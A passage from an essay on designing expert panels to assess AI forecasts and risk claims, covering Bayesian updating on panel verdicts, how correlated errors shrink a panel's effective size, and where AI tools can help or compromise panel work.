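These inputs are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the 0.6 chance that a false claim survives the panel. If that chance were only 20%, a clean report would raise the reader's confidence in the claim to 66%. If the panel barely looked, and true and false claims both passed 90% of the time, the reader should stay at 30%. The 2006 committee's four pages on molecular manufacturing are best treated as this last case. A sponsor could estimate how often false claims survive by slipping a few arguments with deliberate mistakes into the panel's reading and counting how many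 it caught.

The same finding can reasonably move two people by different amounts, because one of them may have already taken it into account. METR's study led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward by a year or more, but Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected something like it.

### Forty members, two opinions

A larger panel looks more convincing, but it may not be worth much more. Suppose each of *n* judges makes an estimate, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at *r*. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent judges has a variance of σ²/*m*, so the panel is worth

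*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With 40 members, as on the UN's panel, and *r* = 0.5, that is 40/20.5, or about two. Adding more people hardly helps, since *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. The 0.5 is again only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for an AI panel. But people who read the same papers and trust the same few measurements will tend to be wrong together.

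Ten members whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth 3.6 independent judges. That is nearly twice as many as the panel of 40 is worth, at a quarter of the cost. A sponsor should therefore look for people who trust different kinds of evidence. LEAP's results suggest that choosing people from different professions won't be enough. Members should also write down their first estimates before they meet, because discussion makes their errors more alike.

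The formula applies to averaging estimates, but large panels are better at finding mistakes. If each of 40 people independently has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one of them will, and the others need only recognise it once that person points it out. So a sponsor could have a large group search the argument for errors and a small, varied group estimate the probability.

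Forecasting methods can be correlated too. The AI Futures Project used several, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Those dates are fairly close, but several of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those would shift many of the dates together.

### Help from the systems under review

AI could do much of a panel's work. ErnestScribbler had AI write almost all the code for the re-analysis of METR's data, which might otherwise have taken a panel's research assistant weeks. AI forecasters, which Alexander says rival the best human ones, could answer the same test questions as the panel's members and give them a score to beat. Sarma and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do the main drafting of their review of AGI forecasts, while people directed, checked and revised it.

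Models are much less reliable at the judging itself. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task similar to assessing arguments about AI risk. For now, a panel should use AI where a person can check the result, as with code, arithmetic and searches for contrary evidence, but only its members should vote.

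The conflict of interest is that the best models come from the companies whose products and claims the panel is judging. METR faced a mild form of this when Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the study, which METR used mostly to analyse data about Anthropic. That doesn't show that the analysis was biased, but a panel could easily remove the doubt by repeating important work with another developer's model. It would have to be careful with confidential data, since Anthropic will not want its training records passing through OpenAI's servers. The panel could avoid that problem by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though it might be somewhat less capable.

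Models from different companies don't make independent errors, because they learn from much of the same text. Consulting models could also make the panel members' own errors more alike. If 40 people whose errors correlate at 0.2 all ask the same assistant to summarise the evidence, and the correlation rises to 0.5, the panel goes from being equivalent to about four and a half independent judges to about two. Members should read the main evidence and record their estimates before they consult a model.
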